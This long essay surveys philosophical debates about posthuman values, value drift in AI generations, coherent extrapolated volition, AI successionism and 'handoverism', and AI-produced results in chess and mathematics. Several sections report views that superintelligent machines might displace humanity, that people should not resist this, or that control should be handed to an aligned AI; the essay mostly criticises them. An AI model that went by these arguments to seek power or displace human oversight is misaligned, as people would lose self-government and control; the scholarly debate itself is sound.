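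Comparisons with other animals make the view plausible. In *Book review*, Bronstein (2010) shares Agar's doubts about Bostrom's expectation that posthumans would still enjoy quantum physics and chess. Bronstein observes that few humans take much joy in picking lice out of each other's hair or using sticks to get ants out of logs. A chimpanzee that became human could enjoy novels but would lose most of its interest in grooming. By a chimpanzee's standards this would be a terrible bargain, and Agar thinks radical enhancement might be a similarly bad one for people.

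He does not object to moderate enhancement, which keeps abilities near the present human range. He thinks radical enhancement, which would take abilities far beyond that range, would promote some human values at the expense of others. People who no longer aged would have so many years to lose that they might become terrified of accidents. They might also lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love. He argues that those who favor radical enhancement must show that such outcomes are very unlikely.

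Agar also denies that preferring humans to posthumans is like racism. Racism harms people who exist, but posthumans are still hypothetical, so a decision not to create them would wrong nobody. This is a good defense of that decision, but it would not justify preferring humans once any posthumans existed.

Blackford doubts that humans share enough values to support Agar's argument. Nearly all societies value their own survival, love of kin and some degree of empathy, but their other values differ a great deal, and some of the conflicts may be permanent. He also argues that human values need not include staying human. Many people have long resented the limits that age puts on them. He thinks the fear of accidents may reflect how a few individuals feel more than how everyone would. Agar accepts that people desire longer lives and stronger minds, so he and Blackford disagree mainly about which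 human values would suffer and how much, which they could debate without mentioning species.

Agar's species-relativism explains why people need not want posthuman goods for themselves, but it does not show that they may ignore posthumans who want them. Dung has value for a dung beetle and none for the beetle's keeper, but most people would still think the keeper had a reason not to take it away.

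The most serious objection is that some practices seem bad whichever species engages in them. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet aliens who eat their own children. The children are conscious and suffer, and the aliens have thought about the custom and kept it even after they became able to change. If all value were relative to species, humans could object on the children's behalf only by human standards, which the aliens would have no reason to accept. Agar can avoid this result because he claims only that certain values are relative, but he then has to say which ones. It seems natural to treat agony as bad for all species and the pleasure of picking lice as good only for some, but many posthuman concerns might be much harder to classify.

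### Values we have not yet experienced

The three views so far treat posthuman values as something foreign that people must either accept or reject. Bostrom suggested that some of them may already be ours. He relied on a theory by the American philosopher David Lewis. According to Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, summarizes the theory as it applies to one person:

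x is a value for you if and only if you would want to want x, if you were perfectly acquainted with x and thinking as clearly as possible.

The theory bases values on what you would *want to want* because people often have desires they would rather be without. A smoker may wish he didn't want a cigarette, and in that case smoking is not one of his values. The theory also concerns what you would want under certain conditions, so something can be a value for you even if you have never wanted it or heard of it.

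Some people with a condition called amusia hear speech normally, but a string quartet sounds to them like someone dropping pans. Suppose a woman has had this condition all her life. She doesn't want to go to concerts, and she doesn't wish that she wanted to. But if she could hear music as other people do, she would love it and be glad that she did. On Lewis's theory, music is already a value for her, because she is already disposed to value it if she hears it properly, so a doctor who offered her a cure would not be imposing his own values on her.

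Bostrom thinks some posthuman ways of living may similarly be valuable to us because of our present dispositions, even though we lack the faculties to appreciate them. If so, we could explore posthuman life without giving up our present values or preferring posthumans to humans. This is the most attractive of the four answers because it could give posthuman goods a claim on us without requiring a moral truth that binds every possible mind.

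Bostrom (2008) adds in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that people who have a capacity are usually the best judges of its value. A young child cannot see why adults make so much fuss about romantic love, and humans might be equally unable to see the point of posthuman emotions. He supports this with evidence that people misjudge lives they have not led. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than become paraplegic, but most people who do become paraplegic find their lives worth living. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not accept any shortening of their lives in exchange for excellent health. The patients were willing to give up much less time than their surrogates had assumed.

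Bostrom also suspects that gifted musicians are especially keen to become more musical, which would suggest that more of such a capacity would still be valuable beyond the human range. But he notes that they may instead have become so good because they cared more about music to begin with. The evidence about paraplegia is ambiguous too. People who become paraplegic may discover that such a life was always better than they had thought, or they may adapt by coming to care about different things. If they adapt, their satisfaction is good evidence about their lives now but much weaker evidence about what they valued before.

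The theory also leaves open whose dispositions count. Lewis lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions that his definition raises. He denied that the definition makes different things valuable for people with different dispositions, but admitted that it comes "too close for comfort" to doing so. Andy Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) discusses what to say if people do not share the relevant dispositions. The woman with amusia might have a sister who would find music tedious even if she could hear it properly. One could then say that music is a value for one sister but not for the other. But if people differed in this way over posthuman goods, humanity would have no single answer about the value of those goods to act on when deciding whether to create posthumans.

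Some posthuman concerns would have no claim of this kind on anyone. A human might become perfectly acquainted with the pattern of Jupiter's moons, think about it as clearly as possible, and still not care. Roden thinks humans and posthumans may be unable to share any standpoint for evaluating both their lives. If he is right, Lewis's theory would help only with the parts of posthuman life that humans were already disposed to value.

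### When experience changes the judge

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change the standards by which they evaluate the experience. Having a first child is one of her examples. A woman cannot know beforehand what it will be like for her, and afterward she may care much less about things that used to matter to her and much more about the child. Paul asks whether someone facing such a choice should go by her current preferences or the ones she will have later.

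This is a problem for Bostrom's argument, because on Lewis's theory acquaintance has to reveal what a person is already disposed to value. Suppose surgeons can give the woman with amusia either of two implants. One lets her hear music normally. The other does the same but also makes her adore anything in B minor. After the second operation she would sincerely say that B minor was wonderful, but we could learn nothing from her opinion about what she had been disposed to value before. Doctors could tell these implants apart because they know how people with normal hearing respond to music. If the implant gave her a posthuman sense that nobody had ever had, they would have nobody to compare her with. It might even be impossible to give her the new sense without changing what she wanted.

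She might also change so much that she was no longer the same person. Bostrom compares this worry with an old one about heaven, that if souls must lose many of their bodily attributes before they enter, the people who arrive may not be the ones who died. He thinks that adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them, and that people can value things other than their own survival. But if the posthuman were someone else, her approval would not show what the original woman would have valued.

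Blackford finds transformative choices less troubling, because people make them all the time. They join the army, train as doctors and have children, knowing that they will come to see things differently. Their present values usually include some openness to new ones. But he accepts that radical enhancement would be unusual. Using a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard, he says that a medical student *aspires* to become something she has seen in others, whereas a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is on an *adventure*. The first people to undergo radical enhancement would be on an adventure, because they would have no role models. He therefore recommends moderate enhancements first, with stops along the way to take stock.

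Small steps would let people learn about each change before making the next, but they would not settle Paul's question about whose preferences count. Suppose a woman takes ten steps, each of which makes her slightly more interested in mathematics and slightly less attached to her friends. After every step she is glad she took it and looks forward to the next. By the end she has no interest in her friends at all. If someone had described this outcome to her at the start, she might have refused to begin. Blackford could reply that growing up is much the same, and few adults think their ten-year-old selves should have had a veto. That is a fair point, but adults generally also think growing up was good for them by standards that other adults share, and nobody yet shares a posthuman's standards.

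### Another word for "ought"

All these answers use concepts such as *value*, *reason* and *ought*. Matti Eklund, who argued that AI systems might invent truly alien languages, asks in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) whether there could be alternatives to these concepts. This is perhaps the hardest form of the problem, because the question could remain open even if humans and posthumans understood each other perfectly and agreed about every other fact.

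Suppose posthumans have a word, "ought*", that plays the same part in their lives as "ought" does in ours. They use it to decide what to do, criticize those who go against it, and feel something like guilt when they go against it themselves. But it applies to different actions. For example, posthumans say that two minds ought* to merge whenever this would speed up mathematics, even if one of them objects. Humans say that nobody ought to merge with an unwilling mind. The two groups are talking about different things, so neither is making a mistake about what the other is talking about.

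It is unclear whether the human word "ought" or the posthuman word "ought*" should guide action. Humans who ask which word they ought to use will probably choose their own, as will posthumans who ask which word they ought* to use. There seems to be a further question about which word is really right, but anyone who asks it has to use some concept of rightness, and the same difficulty arises for that concept. This is a problem even for those who believe in moral truth, because there might be truths about what everyone ought to do and equally solid truths about what everyone ought* to do, and greater minds might be experts only on the second kind.

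Eklund considers the possibility that a word's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. In that case "ought" and "ought*" would refer to the same thing, and humans and posthumans would disagree about it, so at least one side would be wrong. This would remove the problem, but it's not clear how the role alone could determine the right answer, since both groups use their words to decide what to do and still apply them to different actions.

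Davidson's work on interpretation suggests a more modest reply. An interpreter would have little reason to think that a posthuman word meant anything like "ought" unless its users applied it in many of the cases where she would expect them to. A completely different "ought*" may therefore be impossible, or at least impossible to recognize. But posthumans could still use their word as we use "ought" in most ordinary cases and use it differently in cases of copying and merging minds, where Vinge expected human ideas of good and evil to fail.

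### Whether human concerns would bind posthumans

People who lived alongside posthumans would probably worry more about whether human values had any claim on them. If some moral truths hold for every agent, it would be wrong for posthumans to torture humans, whatever posthumans wanted. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, posthumans might know this and do it anyway.

Agar expects that posthumans might give human interests little weight. Bronstein reports his argument that posthumans could exceed humans in ability as much as humans exceed chimpanzees, which would make moral reciprocity impossible. Posthumans with many centuries left to live might see good reason to do medical experiments on ordinary humans. They might also restrict people's freedom for reasons people could not understand. The sociologist James Hughes hopes instead for a democracy in which humans, great apes and posthumans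 all have rights as persons. Agar asks how everyone would come to accept this, given that humans do not extend such rights to apes now.

Lewis's theory offers a little more hope, because posthumans could probably become acquainted with human life much more easily than humans could with theirs. Some might even remember being human. But a farmer who has lived among pigs since childhood may know very well what they enjoy and fear, and still send them to slaughter. Similarly, posthumans who understood human life perfectly would protect it only if they were disposed to care about it. Chalmers's proposals for giving machines human values are attempts to create that disposition from the start.

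## The case that machines can carry human values forward

People who hope that machines will carry human values forward disagree about how this would happen. Some think of the machines as humanity's children, who will take over its culture as children do. Others think human values will survive only if someone succeeds in building them in. A farmer who wants her land to stay a farm after she dies has a similar choice. She can leave it to her son and rely on his having grown up there, though he may still sell it for a parking lot. Or she can leave it to a trust that must keep farming, in which case much depends on how well her lawyer writes the deed.

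### Children of the mind

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case that machines could inherit human culture in *Mind Children* (1988). He drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's proposal that the first living things were clay crystals, which came to use carbon molecules as tools until those molecules eventually replaced them. Moravec thought that culture was about to replace human genes in the same way. He argued that machines already helped keep human culture going, and that once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it could continue without human bodies. People would benefit from the machines' work for a time and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away".

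Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, loosely compared the development of robots to the evolution of animals. He likened the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates, hoped for reptile-like machines within the decade, and expected robots that learn like mammals over the next half century. But the parallel is about abilities, and creatures with similar abilities can live very different lives. Octopuses and humans, for example, separately evolved clever brains and camera-like eyes but have little else in common.

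Adoption is a better comparison for Moravec's purposes. An adopted daughter can carry on her parents' language, religion and business without being related to them, so he is right that inheritance does not require shared genes. But she is still human, and her parents' teaching depends on the capacity for affection, shame and boredom that she already has. A machine that read every book in the house might learn exactly what the parents valued, as an anthropologist would, without coming to value any of it.

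Moravec also described a way for people to become the heirs themselves. In his book, a robot surgeon scans the brain of a conscious patient one thin layer at a time and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. If that worked, the machine would start out with the patient's values, so nobody would have to teach it human values.

### Staying human by merging

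Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that people would gradually merge their minds with machines, and that the resulting world would be "still human" although it had gone beyond biology. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps 2045 as his date for the singularity and expects microscopic robots to start linking brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s.

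Kurzweil can call the merged civilization human because he thinks the essence of humanity is its drive to go beyond its limits. This definition is too generous, because it would count as human a machine that had nothing in common with people except ambition. It might also exclude a contented woman who loves her family and has no wish to improve anything.

Kurzweil has a better argument from gradual replacement. If surgeons replaced one small part of your brain with an equivalent device, you would still be the same person, just as people are after getting a cochlear implant. The surgeons could then replace another part, and so on until nothing biological remained. Chalmers, who made a similar case in 2010, thought that gradual uploading was the safest kind. However, the argument requires each new part to do exactly what the old one did, and Kurzweil wants the new parts to make people far more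 intelligent. Even if each improvement were small, together they could produce a different person.

Kurzweil wrote that no purely technical strategy could guarantee good values in machines that do not begin as people, since a greater intelligence would find a way around anything a lesser one devised. He recommended promoting liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, so that machines would reflect them later, though he admitted that this was vague. The recommendation depends on machines absorbing the values of the society that produces them.

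Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes posthumans who would be "extensions of us" from autonomous machines that would displace humanity like an invasive species on an island. Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, thinks ordinary humans would die out in either case, because posthumans would have no use for them and would want their resources. The danger is real, but that prediction depends on posthumans keeping only what is useful to them. Many people look after elderly parents and pay to protect wolves, so whether posthumans would do the same for us depends on the values they inherit.

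### How far values drift without machines

Hanson thinks human values would keep changing even if machines were kept out. In *On Value Drift*, a 2018 essay, he argued that values have changed throughout history in a pattern resembling a random walk, and he saw no obvious limit to how far they might go. People's ideas about property, war and marriage changed when farming replaced hunting and gathering, though nobody had decided that it should. He expected faster social change to bring faster drift, with or without AI. He also thought that AI systems would at first take over roles held by humans, which would push them toward fairly humanlike values.

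If he is right, people who fear AI because its values may differ from theirs should also fear their own great-grandchildren. Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) attributes the readiness to treat AIs as outsiders partly to prejudice and partly to "fear of change", made worse by ignorance of what AIs will be like. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* calls Hanson "our Nietzsche" for recasting worries about AI doom as part of a general fear of the future.

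A simple model shows how quickly small changes add up. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of the previous generation's values and loses the rest at random. The share of the original values that remains after n generations is

0.95ⁿ.

This is about 51% after 13 generations and 49% after 14. The time it takes depends on how long a generation lasts.

| Length of a generation | Time until under half remains |
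|---|---|
| 25 years | 350 years |
| 1 year | 14 years |
| 1 month | 14 months |
| 2 weeks | 28 weeks |

After 100 generations, only 0.6% would remain. If each generation took two weeks, that would take less than four years. AI laboratories do not yet produce new generations of models that often, but they are using AI to work faster. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code by September and speeding up the development of its successor.

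The model leaves out a great deal. Values can come back after a society has lost them. Suppose that a society has yes-or-no answers to many moral questions, and that each generation has a 5% chance of reversing each answer. The expected share of answers that match the original ones is then

½(1 + 0.9ⁿ),

which is 61% after 14 generations and never falls below half. This is not very comforting, because someone who answered every question by tossing a coin would also get half of them right.

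Some values are also much harder to lose than others. A society that stopped caring for its infants would not last long, so that value tends to survive. Machines would face different pressures. If companies keep the models that customers pay for and drop the rest, helpfulness may last for many generations of models, but this selection would not preserve a value such as fondness for solitude.

Values also aren't separate items of equal weight. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that had every human value except a dislike of boredom. It might find its single best experience and repeat it forever, yet by a simple count it would have lost almost nothing. Losing a value can also be an improvement. Most people are glad that their society no longer shares its ancestors' opinion of slavery, but a model that only counts lost values would treat this change as damage.

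Perhaps the most important omission is that a generation need not learn only from the one before. Photocopies of photocopies get fainter each time, but if every copy is made from the original, the hundredth is as clear as the first. Engineers do something similar when they train each new model largely on human writing and test it against the same human standards. If each model loses 5% of human values relative to that original, 95% survives however many generations pass. The losses would start to compound if machines wrote most of the training material and also did the testing. Drift among machines therefore depends partly on choices their makers can still make.

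### Writing the values in

Bostrom assumed in 1998 that a superintelligence would have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. Yudkowsky came to think that a mistake was much more likely than success, and that even makers who could install their own values perfectly should not do so. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the machine work out what humanity would want under better conditions.

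He began with a man who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The man asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help would give him box B, because he wants the diamond and has made a mistake about where it is. Yudkowsky wanted a machine to make allowances of this kind for everyone and about everything. The procedure has four steps:

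1. The machine estimates what each person would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wished to be, and "had grown up farther together" with everyone else.
2. It checks how far to trust each estimate. The machine may be unsure what the person would want, the person may contradict herself, or the result may be so remote from her present thinking that nobody could easily explain it to her.
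3. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people strongly agree, and acts on them. It needs less agreement to rule something out than to bring it about.
4. If people's improved wishes would favor a different procedure, the machine replaces this one.

The first step resembles Lewis's theory of value, applied to all of humanity at once. Its main attraction is that it leaves room for moral progress. If the ancient Athenians had built a machine with their own values, it might have preserved slavery forever, whereas a machine that acted on what they would have wanted if they had known more might have abolished it. Yudkowsky also hoped to give people less reason to fight over who built the machine, since the result was meant to be the same whoever built it.

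The procedure has several well-known problems. People's improved wishes might have little in common, and they might depend on the order in which people learned things. Someone who visited a slaughterhouse before studying economics might end up with different views about meat from someone who studied economics first. It is also unclear whose wishes should count. Yudkowsky started from people now alive, which leaves out animals and future generations unless living people would want to include them. And to predict a person's wishes accurately, the machine might have to simulate her in such detail that the simulation was conscious and could suffer.

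Checking the result may be the hardest problem. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome and could only veto it. But if the improved versions of people were much wiser than people are now, the judge might be unable to tell a wise result that shocked her from a disastrous one. The plan for giving posthumans human values would then face the same difficulty Vinge saw in understanding posthumans. Yudkowsky and his colleagues later said nobody should attempt the procedure with the first advanced AI, because it was too complicated to get right.

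Chalmers asked in 2010 what place people would have in a world with superintelligent machines, and he found four options:

- **Extinction:** no humans remain.
- **Isolation:** humans live apart from the machines and have little to do with them. Chalmers compared this to a society that shuts itself off from progress.
- **Inferiority:** humans live among the machines as lesser beings, which he thought would make human lives much less significant.
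- **Integration:** humans become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by uploading and then improving the upload.

Chalmers preferred integration. One advantage is that the heirs would start out as humans, with human values. Under isolation or inferiority, people's survival would depend on the machines' goals, and so would depend heavily on how well people had designed the machines. But AI has advanced much faster than uploading, so people will probably have to live with very capable machines before they can join them. Those machines will still need to be designed well, even if people hope for integration later.

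### Whether people may control their heirs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether the danger of drift justifies more control in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), a series of essays that takes Hanson's accusation of prejudice seriously. Carlsmith doubts its main premise, since he thinks AIs are more likely than future humans to kill people or take their property. But he also considers what would follow if Hanson were right and human values would eventually drift so far that the future was worthless by present standards. Hanson compares AIs with human descendants to make people more relaxed about AI, but the comparison could then just as easily give anyone who cared about the future a reason to control their descendants too.

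Carlsmith thinks the usual arguments about AI also lead to the uncomfortable conclusion that powerful people would be dangerous. Many writers argue that a machine whose values were only slightly wrong would produce a terrible world if it pursued them with enough power. But people's values differ slightly from one another too, so the same argument should apply to them. For example, two readers may agree about nearly every novel they have read, although one cares mostly about plot and the other about prose, because good novelists usually supply both. If each could order a book with as much as possible of what she cared about and nothing else, neither could bear to read the other's.

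Carlsmith's best answer is that human values include tolerance, respect for boundaries, and a willingness to share power with those who want other things, as well as preferences about outcomes. He would like people to extend these norms to AIs where they can. On this view, heirs could differ greatly from us as long as they inherited our better ways of living with disagreement. A designer would have to pass on much less than a full copy of human values, but would still have to pass on these norms, because a machine that wants the whole galaxy for its project will not respect boundaries just because its ancestors did.

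Hanson has long argued that shared laws are enough. In a 2009 essay, he asked readers to imagine having to emigrate. Most would look for a country where they could prosper and where the law protected them from theft and violence, without consulting a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson applies similar reasoning to a mild AI revolution, in which the machines seized the right to own themselves but left other property alone. Because AIs could multiply easily, their wages would stay near the cost of keeping them running, so the right to those wages would be worth little. Humans who owned other assets could still live well.

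This is the strongest reply from those who would let values drift, because it explains how people could be safe among strangers. But it works only if the strangers keep obeying the law when they no longer need to. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them once it had the power. Many citizens would also be appalled if the state robbed an emigrant, and this helps protect her, so she relies on shared values more than she may notice.

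The best reply from those who favor control is that people should understand value drift thoroughly before they allow much of it, as a comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues. The commenter grants that caution could stifle the future permanently, but points out that humanity may have a billion years ahead and can spend more than the next ten thinking before it gives up and lets evolution take its course. People could still choose to allow drift later, but they might not be able to undo it once it happened.

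One might still object to choosing anyone's values for them. Carlsmith discusses *The Abolition of Man* (1943), in which the writer C. S. Lewis warned that a generation able to mold its descendants as it pleased would leave them weaker, since they would have to live with its choices. The warning applies well to children, who will grow up with some human inclinations even if their parents impose very little, but less well to a new machine. A neural network has no preferences before training, and whatever its makers train it on will give it some dispositions. They therefore cannot avoid influencing what it becomes, though they can leave its values open to revision. The objection is much stronger if the machine already exists and has wishes of its own that its makers would have to override.

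### Successors without shared values

Some people think that humanity's heirs need not share human values or leave room for humans. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, argued for this kind of succession in a 2025 podcast interview. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist.

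Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that machines will gain power, not that people should welcome this or that they have no influence over which machines gain it. Sutton also compares AI to children, whom parents guide for a while and then let go. He told his interviewer that people could choose to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them, or see them as strangers and be horrified. People can choose how they feel about the machines, but that choice cannot determine whether the machines continue anything people care about.

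One language can give way to another through gradual change or through replacement. Latin turned into French over many centuries. Parents and children could probably always understand each other, yet a Roman could not have read modern French. French speakers have some claim to be carrying Latin on, although they have kept few of its words unchanged. But when settlers drive out a people and bring their own language, the old one ends, even if the settlers borrow its place names. Machines that descend from us without sharing our values can still carry something on, as French did Latin, if the people who live through each step understand and largely accept it. Sutton partly adopts this condition, since he said in the same interview that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. A succession that most people opposed would be much more like the arrival of the settlers.

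Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, set a higher standard with his idea of a *worthy successor*, and he discusses what one might look like in the interview that accompanies TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. He has elsewhere defined it as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it determine the future of life in humanity's place. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. When one speaker suggested that AI could remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that view.

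Faggella's definition brings human values back in, because it requires that "you" prefer the successor. If people judge the successor by their own standards after careful thought, he is asking for something close to what Yudkowsky wanted, though he is more willing to let humanity disappear. If the right standard is something else, he needs a moral truth that holds for every mind. His guests do not agree on a standard. When Faggella interviewed Hanson for *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson was mainly concerned that civilization was losing its ability to adapt. Adaptability would certainly help a successor last, but rats and bacteria are also very adaptable, so it is not enough reason to prefer one.

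Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, tries to explain why such views are spreading. Many people who build AI have heard that it may be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. An ideology in which AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves this tension by letting them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. Kulveit finds elements of this ideology in quotations from Moravec, Sutton and Faggella, including Moravec's description of future machines as "ourselves in more potent form".

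One reader of the essay objected that a similar story could explain almost any belief, including the belief that AI is dangerous, which may flatter people by giving them a secret of great importance. Kulveit replied that in subjects as difficult as ethics and the distant future, people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position, so they tend to choose one that suits them. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had described. The reader is right that such an explanation cannot show successionism to be false, but it does make the view's popularity among AI developers poor evidence for it, since the view might have spread among them whether or not it was true.

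Kulveit's direct arguments are more persuasive. He accepts that some future humanity might choose to hand the world to machines after long reflection, but points out that such a choice would be little evidence that the successors likely to emerge from present competition would be any good. He thinks people can still become much wiser, individually and together, and should pursue that first. Most people also want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could probably get their way only by force or trickery.

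The best successionist reply is that preferring humans as such looks like the prejudices that earlier generations overcame. If machines could be conscious and live better lives than people do, it may be wrong to hold them back. Kulveit himself says that flatly denying AIs moral status is unsound. But every earlier widening of moral concern added someone to the group that mattered, as when women gained the vote and men kept theirs. The comparison supports making room for conscious machines, but not removing the people who are already here.

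### Handing over to a machine that shares our values

If the design instead succeeds completely, and people build a superintelligence that cares about everything they care about, it might seem sensible to let it run the world. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found that many people in San Francisco's AI circles regard this as one of the better outcomes. She discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They could ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

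Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. The dispute became public in late November, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that AI companies were split. The same day, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replied that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

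Self-determination is a difficult value to hand over to a machine, whatever Amodei believes. A machine can provide people with clean water without their taking part, but it cannot govern them and leave them self-governing, just as a tutor who writes a perfect essay for his pupil has not taught her to write. A machine that shared all human values would share this one too, and would presumably give many decisions back to people.

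Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any such arrangement would last. He writes that most AI companies know people do not want a handover but have no better plan, and that the alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligent machines. A machine that gave decisions back to people could also take them away again, so people would govern themselves only as long as the machine allowed it.

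## What superhuman AI results show about human understanding

In 1998 Vinge and his critics relied on examples like goldfish and wristwatches because there was almost no superhuman work to examine. Machines have since surpassed the best human chess players and, during 2026, solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. If unaltered people lack a capacity that superhuman thought depends on, experts who study these results might be starting to notice, whereas if universality is right, they should be able to follow the results, however slowly.

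### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It seems to have rediscovered many familiar human ideas about the game, though it could have developed quite different ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) describes simple statistical tests of the network's internal activity that found concepts much like those of human players.

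Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. A neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and a concept may correspond to a pattern in those numbers. Their study, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2025, had four stages:

1. They used an optimization method to find patterns that distinguished lines of play AlphaZero preferred from lines it rejected.
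2. They kept a pattern only if another AI player could learn it from examples.
3. They discarded patterns that added nothing to what human games already contained.
4. They tested grandmasters on positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then tested them on new positions.

The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. All four did better on the second test than on the first. They had to work out each idea from positions and moves, since nobody could explain it to them in words. This favors universality, because people could learn something a machine had found that was missing from human play.

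The sample was very small, however, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practiced on ordinary positions. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. A player can also learn to find certain moves without being able to say what those moves have in common.

The second stage limits the result more seriously. The researchers kept only the concepts that another AI player could learn from examples, so they may have discarded the ones that people would find hardest. They showed that people can learn some of AlphaZero's new concepts, but they could not show that people can learn all of them.

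There is some evidence that a chess network's other ideas are stranger. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". They may be right, but the deeper layers are also closer to the final choice of a move, so the network might have already used a concept such as central control and no longer need to represent it.

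### A theorem that nobody can yet explain

Vinge gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something that enhanced people might find obvious. The hypothesis implies that the distribution of prime numbers never differs too much from what is expected. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude.

Alpöge published the proof without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which people or machines can write proofs in steps small enough for a computer to check. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the code through several checking programs, and the organizations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof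 the next day.

The theorem is therefore true, and mathematicians can use it. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they had already proved hundreds of results that began "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". These all became theorems at once, without anyone having to follow Alpöge's argument. But people cannot yet apply the argument's method to other problems, because they do not know what the method is. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, an expert on computer-checked proof at Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

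The Riemann proof passed a computer check before anybody understood it, but mathematicians can also understand much of a proof that would fail such a check as written. For decades specialists have used and explained the main ideas in the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. In November the company Axiom Math translated that proof into computer-checked form and, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable.

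Even a computer check depends on a little human understanding. A program can confirm that the code proves some statement, but people have to check that it is the one they care about. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, and the checks established that the code states it correctly. It is a larger task with hundreds of results. On October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, of which 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

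The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Riemann result is not a proof, because people must be able to share and understand a proof, and it should give them insight. This is a good description of what mathematicians want from proofs, but an awkward definition of one. If someone explains the argument clearly in 2030, the same 17 million lines would become a proof without any change to them. It is simpler to say that Alpöge and Claude proved the theorem and that people do not yet understand the proof.

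### Long, badly written or too deep

Vinge's supporters might take the Riemann proof as the first sign of his opaque wall because it is so long. Reading its code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take nearly twenty months.

The length of a computer-checked proof is a poor measure of how hard its ideas are. In September, Anthropic used a large group of AI agents to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into the proof language Lean. They produced about 13 million lines of code, though number theorists have understood the proof since the 1990s. The code is so long because it spells out every step a trained reader would skip.

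A version of the Riemann proof for human readers would currently run to 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge first said it would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had inflated the figure as a joke. He also said that most of the argument was probably unnecessary. If he is right, much of the difficulty comes from unnecessary material that someone could remove.

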